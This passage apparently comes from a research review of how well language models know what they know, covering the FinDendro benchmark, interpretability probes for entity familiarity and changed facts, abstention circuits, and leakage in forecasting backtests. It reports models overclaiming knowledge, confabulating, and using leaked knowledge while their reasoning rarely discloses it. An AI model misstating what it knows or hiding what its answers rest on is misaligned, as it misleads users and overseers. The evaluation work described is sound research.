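Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know about facts tied to specific dates with what they claim to know. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. It tests whether a model can tell which of these facts it knows. It does not test for outdated answers, because the answer to a question such as "What was inflation in June 2023?" never changes.

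Each fact produces four separate multiple-choice prompts:

- **Value.** The model picks from four numbers about one typical monthly change apart, or, for interest rates, from "raised", "lowered" and "unchanged".
- **Recall.** Each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, so the model chooses an answer and a claim together.
- **Predict.** This has the same paired options, but the prompt asks for a prediction, and the claim is that the model already knows the outcome.
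- **Dated prediction.** This is the Predict prompt with an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month.

Some answers would be easy to guess. Repeating last month's value gives the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues excluded those when measuring accuracy. The interest rate did not change in 78% of months, so they gave the three outcomes equal weight when averaging accuracy. After the exclusions, 1,340 facts remained, on which guessing would score about 27%.

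| Model | Accuracy | Claimed to know | Accuracy where it claimed to know | Accuracy where it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models they tested have learned more than they claim. This is clearly true of GPT-5, but the first two columns exaggerate the gap because the claims cover all 2,226 facts while accuracy covers only 1,340, and because accuracy includes lucky guesses. If a model has learned a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest with a 27% chance of being right, its accuracy is $k + 0.27(1-k)$, which gives a rough estimate of $k$. The claims for the same 1,340 facts can be calculated from the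 paper's other results.

| Model | Estimated share known | Claimed to know, same facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 52% |

On this estimate, GPT-5 still claims to know fewer facts than it does, and Llama claims to know more than twice as many as it does. The other two models claim to know nearly the same number of facts as they do, but DeepSeek is often wrong about which ones. By the same formula, it knows only about half of the facts it claims to know and almost 30% of those it says it doesn't know.

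The same model can be overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another. Llama claimed to know 53% of the macroeconomic figures and got 32% right, but on share prices it got more right than it claimed to know. GPT-5 had its largest gap on share prices, where it claimed to know 5% and got 59% right. Developers may have trained models to disclaim knowledge of precise market data, even when the models can recall it.

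Models can also claim knowledge of periods for which their answers are no longer accurate. Llama's accuracy fell to about chance on questions about periods after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for seven more quarters, until early 2023. Its developer's stated cutoff is December 2023. *LLMLagBench* found that the same model's knowledge of news lasted well into 2023, so its claims may reflect general familiarity with that period but not knowledge of exact figures. For GPT-5, accuracy and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. The size of these gaps depends partly on the thresholds used. With a different setting, Llama's gap was still six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

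### Whether "I know" measures confidence

Like an abstention rate, the share of "I know" answers depends on the model's threshold as well as its confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 95% confidence to 100 answers and 60% to another 100, and gets 95 and 60 of them right. If it says "I know" only for the first group, it does so for 50% of the facts but gets 77.5% right, so it appears to understate its knowledge.

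GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know the answer, so it may simply apply a strict standard for what counts as knowing. A model may also infer an answer it does not remember. For example, if it recalls inflation in May and July, it can often pick the right figure for June and still honestly reply "I do not know this value". FinDendro's controls rule out copying the previous month's figure but not this kind of inference.

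Claiming too much knowledge is harder to explain away than claiming too little. Qwen3-8B was right on 38% of the facts it claimed to know, not far above the 27% expected from guessing, and that is too low for any ordinary meaning of "I know". The results are therefore decent evidence that the smaller models are overconfident, but weak evidence that GPT-5 is underconfident. The finding about smaller models still needs some caution, because they sometimes choose options for reasons unrelated to content, such as position.

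The models' claims to know a fact do help predict whether they answer correctly. Within the same period, GPT-4o was 39 percentage points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on the others, GPT-5 was 18 points more accurate, and DeepSeek was only 8 points more accurate.

An instruction can change how much a model claims to know with little effect on its accuracy. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's share fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy, and DeepSeek's rose from 37% to 46%. GPT-5 and Llama were arguably following the instruction, since someone living in May 2023 could not know June's inflation. Their claims in this condition therefore describe the pretended situation rather than what the models know, so telling a model to forget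 is a doubtful safeguard in forecasting tests.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently if asked for probabilities. FinDendro's questions would suit a test of this, because each numerical fact already has four possible values and a known answer. A tester could ask for a probability on each value and compute a Brier score for each month before and after a model's effective cutoff.

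## Evidence from inside the model

Answers, stated confidence and token probabilities are all outputs. Before producing them, a model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and revises the list in each of its layers. If the activations differ between questions the model can and can't answer, they contain information that could keep its confidence calibrated, even if the output doesn't reflect it.

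### What a probe can show

The usual tool for finding such information is a linear probe, a very small classifier that researchers train on the activations while leaving the model unchanged. From the activations $h$ at one layer, the probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and $b$ to predict a label, such as whether the model's answer is right. If the probe also works on questions outside its training set, the activations contain information about the label in a simple form.

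Even if a probe can predict errors from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. The activations reflect whether a question is about a footballer or a politician, and a probe could learn from its labels that the model makes more mistakes about footballers. That probe would predict errors even if nothing in the model represented the model's own reliability. To test whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to strengthen or remove it and see whether the answers change.

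### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of familiarity. This auxiliary network rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning. They asked Gemma 2 models about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

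In the middle layers, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown names, across all four types of entity. Their correlation with the probability of the token they were active on was at most 0.07, so they don't simply respond to surprising words.

The model does use the unknown-name feature. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made the model refuse much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The strengthening was extreme, about twice the usual size of the activations, so the removal is better evidence of what the feature normally does.

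They then tested the features on 283 songs released after August 2024, which they took as the end of the models' knowledge.

| Model | Known-name feature active | Unknown-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The signal is therefore in the right direction for new entities, but the unknown-name feature in the Gemma models missed almost half of them. It may have missed some because older songs have the same titles.

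### When a name is only half familiar

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such features lead to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default, because a circuit that is active on any question pushes it to reply that it lacks information. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this circuit and let the model answer. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because his unknown name doesn't activate these features. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

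A familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model doesn't know the particular fact. For example, someone might ask for a paper by a researcher whose name appears often in the training data but whose papers the model never learned. The name suppresses the refusal, and the model then has to produce a title. The most plausible title may be that of a famous paper from the same field, and the model could give it a high probability. Anthropic reports that such misfires happen without any intervention when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. It also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

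*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models. The activations of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated familiar from unfamiliar names about as well as the test could measure, but the model answered none of the questions about 42 well-known athletes fully correctly. The larger models answered 2, 10 and 19 fully correctly. Familiarity alone is therefore a poor basis for confidence in an answer.

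If a familiar name suppresses doubt in this way, overconfidence may be greatest for moderately well-known entities, whose names are more familiar to the model than their details. Comparisons of very common with very rare entities, like the one by Ye and colleagues, would miss this peak. Ferrando and colleagues excluded many such entities when they discarded those about which the model had only a little knowledge.

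### Why models answer unanswerable questions

Models can also fail to abstain when they do have a signal that a question is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a reply begins, a model has a raw score for every possible first token. They took the highest score among tokens that start an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that start an abstention, such as "I don't know":

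$$\Delta = \max_{\text{answer}} z - \max_{\text{abstain}} z$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

The test questions came from three datasets. One contains questions with no definite answer, and the questions in the other two came with a text that lacked the necessary information. $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on about 32% of the answerable ones.

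Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each model component to find which ones affected $\Delta$. Typically about 5% did. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted late and were often too weak to outweigh the earlier ones. Moderately strengthening the late components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but raised mistaken abstentions from 32% to 42%, as changing the threshold for answering would.

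A small network trained on the components' separate contributions made the right decision on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of $\Delta$, and mistaken abstentions fell to 13%. The same kind of network trained on an equal number of other components reached 69%. But an existing detector that reads the full activations reached 79%, so the information isn't found only in the circuit.

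These models had more information about whether a question was answerable than their replies reflected. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it provides little evidence about calibration on rare facts.

### A probe for facts that have changed

Information about changed facts is harder to explain, because a model can't have learned of a change after its training data ended. The most striking result comes from Elbadry and colleagues' study of heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Their dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering 2010 to 2026, with answers from a database that records when each holder took over.

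Elbadry and colleagues use "stale recall" in an unusual sense, to mean naming someone who had already left the post before the cutoff. They separately count answers that name the person who held the post at the cutoff, and call an answer a confabulation if it matches no recorded holder of the post. The next table shows the wrong answers to questions whose correct answer had changed since the cutoff.

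| Model | Training cutoff | Earlier holder | Holder at cutoff | Confabulation | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 | 0.84 |

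Every model confabulated more often than it gave either kind of outdated answer. A second probe distinguished the paper's "stale recall" from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

The output also contained some information about this difference. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for "stale recall" and 2.93 for confabulations. About 31% of the "stale recall" answers were more confident than the typical correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if both groups were equally confident.

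The last column of the table is for the main probe, which predicts whether a fact has changed since the model's cutoff. Methods based on uncertainty or correctness stayed close to chance on the same task. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that change since training has its own direction in the activations, nearly perpendicular to those for uncertainty and correctness, and that methods based on uncertainty or correctness therefore cannot detect it.

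The models' low accuracy is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. By the paper's counts, they named the right holder for only about 8% to 24% of the questions about unchanged facts. They had good reason to be uncertain about both changed and unchanged facts, so their uncertainty could hardly distinguish the two groups. The near-perpendicular directions are also weak evidence on their own, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

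### What the changed-fact probe could be reading

The probe can't be detecting the change itself, so it must be using something that predicts change. One obvious candidate is how often a post changes hands. If half the questions were about coaches, 80% of whom had changed, and half were about owners, 10% of whom had changed, a probe that used only the type of post would have an AUROC of 0.85, as high as the three newest models' results. Activations could also reflect other legitimate clues, such as a term limit or a resignation announced before the cutoff.

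The year in the question is another possible cue, since a post is more likely to have a new holder by 2026 than by 2024. Elbadry and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions about years after each model's cutoff, and AUROC fell by 0.07 on average. The year can still be a cue within that window, because later years are more likely to follow a change.

No fact appeared in both the training and test sets for the main result, so the probe can't have memorised which posts changed. The probe also gave low scores when a model named a former holder for a fact that had not changed since the cutoff, so it wasn't simply detecting former holders. But none of the baselines predicts change from the type of post and the year alone, which would have been the most useful comparison.

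The cross-cutoff experiment was meant to rule out the question itself as an explanation. It gave two models the same questions about posts whose holder had changed between their training cutoffs, so the fact had changed since training only for the model with the earlier cutoff. Across twelve pairs of models, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time.

This result is less conclusive than it looks, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. A probe for a model with a 2022 cutoff could give a high score to any question about 2023 or later, and a probe for a model with a 2024 cutoff could do the same for 2025 or later. A question about 2024 would then score high on the first probe and low on the second, as in the experiment, even though both scores depended only on the year. The restriction on years makes such a crude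 rule unlikely, but the two probes could still differ in subtler ways.

Some of the questions also came from the probes' training data. One comparison used 985 questions, but the held-out fifth of the dataset contains only about 700. For the other 280 or so, at least one probe may have learned the label directly. A fairer comparison would use only held-out facts and check whether the type of post and the dates alone give the same result.

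Even a clean result could occur without the earlier model containing any trace of the change. The later model may have learned about the new holder, which would lower its probe's score, while the earlier model's activations reflect only that the post often changes hands. In that case, the result would show only that the probes respond to what each model has learned.

The paper's interventions support this more modest reading. In Llama 2, removing a direction associated with outdated answers changed none of 300 outputs. Strengthening it shifted scores between competing names, but for correct answers and confabulations as well as outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction encodes competition between possible holders of a post rather than staleness specifically. Posts with many past holders would produce more competition.

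A signal for turnover would still be useful for lowering confidence in old answers. But the probe's training gave equal weight to changed and unchanged facts, so its raw scores aren't calibrated probabilities. The six models are also small and old, and four kinds of post may not represent changing facts in general.

### Probes of forecasting models

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested the calibration of a probe directly. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. It answered open-ended questions, such as where a court hearing would take place, and stated the probability that its answer was right. Most prompts included retrieved news articles. The probe combined activations from across the prompt and the model's reasoning, and was trained to predict whether each answer would turn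 out right.

They also trained probes for two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Each test used about 300 questions, with ten attempts at each.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probes were clearly better calibrated than the stated forecasts, but the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the outcomes of thousands of similar questions, while the stated forecasts were not corrected. When Eternis-Forecaster stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and a user with the same outcomes could correct for that. For this model, the probe ranked answers no better than the stated forecasts did, so such a correction might have worked just as well as the probe.

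Sarfati and colleagues made the fairer comparison in mathematics, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. On unfamiliar competition problems, the ECE was 0.125 for corrected stated confidence and 0.143 for the probe.

The GLM results are stronger evidence of unused information, because a simple correction of that kind can't improve the ranking of answers. Some of the probes' advantage may come from answers or probabilities that the model had already written in its reasoning. With those cases removed, GLM-4.5-Air's probe was still ahead by 0.11 in AUROC, but GLM-4.7-Flash's lead shrank to 0.055, which could be due to chance.

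The probe's ECE of 0.044 is probably also somewhat too low, because Sarfati and colleagues compared 756 combinations of layer, probe type and position on the same test questions. The probe's advantage over stated forecasts was smaller on new sources. On sports news, the ECE was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for stated forecasts, and on questions from Al Jazeera it was 0.140 and 0.178.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to events after training, because Sarfati and colleagues don't give the models' training cutoffs and some outcomes may have been in the training data. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when a retrieved article mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the prompt contains a strong candidate. This can't explain the probe's small advantage on the sports questions,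 which came without articles.

Internal signals aren't automatically calibrated, and the type of probe affects their calibration. Probes that weighted some tokens more heavily ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Sarfati and colleagues read the probabilities of candidate answers directly from a larger version of the forecaster, without having it reason first. On a third of the questions, nearly all the probability was on one answer, but that answer was right only 54% of the time.

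## Backtests on events after the training cutoff

Testing forecasts on future events requires waiting for those events to resolve. A backtest avoids the wait by using events that have already resolved, but did so after the model's training data ended. For example, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ask whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistics office released the figure on 13 August, so a tester can now score the forecast immediately, even though the release is still in the future for a model whose training data ends in April.

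In a backtest, the tester picks a forecast date, asks every question as of that date, and gives the model only material published earlier. The model states a probability, and the tester compares it with the outcome. This works only if there is no leakage (information about the outcome reaching the model) and if someone could plausibly have asked the same questions at the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports both problems in published backtests.

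### Leakage through training

Leaked outcomes can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time. If it remembers the outcomes of half the test events from its training data, it gets those right, and its accuracy at 90% confidence rises to 85%. The calibration gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, although the model is no better at forecasting.

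A model may still know the outcomes of some events after its stated cutoff. Developers may collect post-training data later than pretraining data, and a chatbot's system prompt can contain news. Paleka and colleagues cite a Claude app whose system prompt reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release, which its weights cannot contain.

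Both precautions leave few usable questions for new models, so some testers have used older events and told the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this approach with nine models and 477 yes/no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest.

| Average Brier score | Resolved before all cutoffs | Resolved after all cutoffs |
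|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Human forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened suggest that the two sets were about equally hard, but the models did far better on the older set. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 made them worse on that set, as expected, but closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions and only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data covers elections and wars much more heavily.

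Two further comparisons make it unlikely that the newer questions were simply harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of 2024, had a Brier score of 0.136 on questions from the last three months of that year. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 on the same questions. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. Each model's score also jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025. Fresher background knowledge may have helped DeepSeek, but it would not explain such abrupt jumps.

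Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to detect this leakage. When the models had to reason before answering, under 2% of their explanations mentioned anything after the pretended cutoff, yet the gap persisted. It was larger for models trained to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067). *Simulated Ignorance Fails* suggests that such training teaches models to justify an answer they already know, though the reasoning models may also remember more outcomes. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the explanations for 2,769 forecasts into claims and checks when each became public. It finds substantial leakage under standard prompting, but this method can detect leakage only in what a model writes down.

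Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date hardly changed its accuracy in FinDendro, too. A backtest on events from before the cutoff therefore cannot measure calibration on future events, regardless of the prompt.

### Leakage through search

Many forecasting systems search the news before they answer, and the date filters of ordinary search engines let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked about 390 resolved questions on each of two engines. Searches returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. They returned pages that directly revealed the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively. The Brier score was 0.24 with clean documents and 0.10 with strongly leaking ones.

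Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and the sidebar of an old article may show current headlines. Even with such pages removed, search results can reveal later events because a current search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently. Even if those pages are correctly dated, their prominence reflects the later pandemic.

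Screening can reduce leakage to a low level. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 sampled search results (1.37%) still leaked after filtering. But a model may see dozens of results for one question. If leaks were independent, a model that saw 50 results would see at least one leak about half the time, though many leaks would have no bearing on the question.

A frozen archive is safer to search. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) lets models search only Reddit posts written before the forecast date, using monthly copies that nobody can edit afterwards. This keeps later information out of the search results, but a model may still have learned it in training.

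### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of questions can reveal outcomes even when the model has no later information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can infer from the question being scored in 2025 that the answer is No. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial for the same reason.

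Keeping only the questions that have already resolved distorts measured calibration even if it doesn't affect the model's forecasts. For example, a tester might start with 100 questions about whether something will happen by the end of the year, each with a true probability of 40%. Halfway through the year, 20 of the events have happened, so the tester keeps those 20 questions and drops the other 80, which have no result yet. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 40% to every question now has an ECE of 0.60, because every remaining question resolved Yes. Testers can avoid this by including a question only if they could have verified either answer by the time of the test.

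Questions written from news reports after the event have a different bias, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on questions from this dataset by exploiting such patterns.

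Balancing the outcomes can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look badly miscalibrated. Ye and colleagues took their questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. In their pool, 83% of the yes/no markets resolved No, but they selected 106 that resolved Yes and 110 that resolved No. Suppose a forecaster gave 30% to some of the original markets, and 30% of those resolved Yes. If selection depended only on the outcome, about 67% of the ones left after balancing would have resolved Yes.

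They also kept only markets where the Reddit archive strongly supported the side that later won. Wang and colleagues point out that this favours questions the archive already answers.

Other question sets differ from real use in their topics. Half of the 6,402 questions in one version of ForecastBench, a live benchmark, came from a single database of armed conflict. Questions from betting and forecasting sites also come with public human forecasts. A model that saw these in training or finds them by searching can match their accuracy by copying them. Wrong outcome labels are a smaller problem. Paleka and colleagues mention an error rate of 1% to 5% when a model with search determines the outcomes. If 5% of labels are wrong, events that a forecaster correctly rates at 99% would appear to happen only 94% of the time.

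### What the scores say about calibration

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, giving them only the question and no search. On the half that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.216. The 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 scored 0.210, too close to the base-rate score to tell apart, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.234, clearly worse than the base rate.

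The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the constant forecast uses a frequency that nobody knew in advance. But newer models have a similarly small lead. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 without search had a Brier score of 0.202, and always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.236.

A model can be well calibrated even if its forecasts are only slightly better than the base rate. Li and colleagues split Claude Opus's score into resolution, which measures how well the model tells likely events from unlikely ones, and reliability, the penalty for miscalibration. Resolution fell from 0.048 on markets that resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.034 on later ones. Reliability also fell, from 0.023 to 0.012, so Opus was at least as well calibrated on the later markets, where its forecasts typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points.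 The margins of error overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that calibration got much worse.

The date dividing the older markets from the newer ones does not match every model's training cutoff. Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,152 of the newer markets, and about 480 of those resolved before its training data ended in January 2026. It still did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions. All six models scored slightly worse on the older markets than on the newer ones, the opposite of the pattern in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Many Polymarket questions are probably too obscure for a model to remember the outcome. For the Claude models, heavily traded markets were at least as easy as lightly traded ones before the dividing date, but harder after it. This fits the idea that recall helps mainly with famous events.

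Topic made more difference than model version or size. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, whereas the larger Qwen's overall score was only 0.024 better than the smaller one's. But these are raw Brier scores, which can be low on a topic simply because nearly every question resolves No. The topic results are also unstable across models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 geopolitics markets, its worst result on any topic with at least 20 markets.

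A model's memory of similar events may also affect its forecasts. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested how well four leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, remembered past markets. Forecasts were worse where a model misremembered the outcomes of the ten most similar markets, and this association was three times as strong as the one for not remembering them at all. This is a correlation, but it suggests that false memories may harm forecasts more than missing ones do. For markets that were still open, the researchers could measure only how far forecasts were from the market price, and they report a link between this distance and overall recall.

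Hindcast doesn't report ECE, but its accuracy and Brier scores give evidence on calibration. If a model is right 66% of the time and always gives its chosen side a 66% probability, its Brier score is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22. A higher score at the same accuracy means the model's varying confidence added more error than information. The next table shows this comparison for five of the nine small open models, run without search.

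| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Same choices at one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5% | 0.214 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 0.234 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.1% | 0.375 | 0.246 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5% | 0.297 | 0.248 |

All nine models scored worse than they would have if they had made the same choices at a fixed confidence, though the difference was tiny for the best ones. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right side two times in three but scored no better than if it had always forecast 50%. Balancing the outcomes may have caused some of this, but it can hardly explain Llama 3.2 3B's score of 0.375. That model must have been very confident in many wrong answers.

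In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested the confidence of 13 models on 2,256 Metaculus questions and concluded that higher accuracy does not mean better calibration. GPT-2 XL and OLMo 7B Instruct had similar accuracy on yes/no questions (67% and 65%) but different confidence errors (0.45 and 0.38). However, the error is the distance from a target based on the human crowd's forecast, not from the outcome. If the crowd gave 100% to the right answer, the formula sets the target at only 0.73, so a model that was certain and right would still be penalized. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well models' confidence matches outcomes, and the models it tested are small and old.

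### Time since the cutoff

A model's background knowledge becomes more outdated over time after its cutoff, so its forecasts could become overconfident even if no outcomes leaked. Very few studies measure this, and there seems to be no published curve of calibration error against months since the cutoff for any current model.

The closest results show little change with time since the cutoff. Li and colleagues excluded markets that resolved near the cutoff, and the Brier score stayed between 0.180 and 0.195 as they widened the excluded period from 0 to 360 days. But the question sets overlap heavily, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not split scores by time since the cutoff. Yuan and colleagues found no steady decline either. GPT-2's accuracy was 58% on all yes/no questions after its 2017 cutoff and 59% on those after December 2023, but it had so little skill to begin with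 that its accuracy could hardly fall.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports ECE before and after each model's own cutoff for 500 scientific questions. Splitting the questions this way is right, but two periods are too few to distinguish a sudden loss of recall from a gradual decline. Measuring the decline would require comparable question sets at several forecast dates. Wang and colleagues can generate such sets automatically and have done so for March and July 2026, but they changed the search tools between the two dates, so the scores can't be compared.

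### What a good backtest score supports

The July set, FABench, is the most careful recent backtest. It has 287 questions on nine subjects, and half the questions are about finance and the economy. With search, ECE was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although their Brier scores were close (0.173 and 0.181).

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance alone. GPT-6 Astra's ECE of 0.058 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, while Opus 5.5's result probably reflects some real miscalibration. The margin of error is wider than this suggests, because all the questions have the same forecast date and one economic surprise could decide many of them. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can top such a ranking by betting confidently on a factor that affects many questions and being lucky,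 so they recommend testing on several separate periods.

Leakage through training is probably small, but the test can't rule it out. All but one of the eight models were released after the forecast date, so FABench does not meet the stricter rule of using only events after release. Wang and colleagues argue that the models did not know the outcomes, since their scores without search were only slightly better than that of a constant 50% forecast. The best of those scores, 0.202 for Opus 5.5, could come from modest forecasting skill or from a model that knew 14% of the outcomes and gave the base rate for the rest.

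Leakage through search also seems small. A reviewing model withheld 16% of web pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found only 14 that it had first let through even though they contained information from after the forecast date. Forecasts scored nearly the same with an archive collected before the forecast date as with screened web search.

The choice of questions is a weaker point. Wang and colleagues' examples include a Polymarket question on whether GPT-6 would come out by 30 September. They accepted only markets that had resolved by 16 September, so this question could enter the set only if the answer was Yes. They also wrote some questions, including those on sports and geopolitics, after the events and with access to the open web.

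GPT-6 Astra's score therefore supports only the claim that, with this search tool, its probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on these 287 questions from the summer of 2026, and that any leakage was probably too small to account for most of its performance. New question sets are needed to test whether this holds for other subjects or periods, and they would have to contain only questions that nobody can answer yet to rule out leaked outcomes altogether.

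## Live forecasting tournaments

In a live tournament, forecasters commit to their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. No training data or search result can contain the answer, which prevents the main forms of leakage. The organisers also have to choose their questions in advance, so they can't write them around events that have already happened.

Live tests take weeks or months to produce results, and by then newer models may have replaced the ones tested. Early results cover only the questions that have resolved so far, which can distort calibration just as it does in backtests. Forecasters can't look up the outcomes, but they can still find other people's forecasts and copy them.

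### How ForecastBench and FutureEval work

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts rank among the most accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes the benchmark's two kinds of question. Dataset questions apply fixed templates to regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting and betting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket, and often concern one-off events.

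Each round has 250 questions of each kind, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data. On market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Their score is their own Brier score minus that of the market price on the due date:

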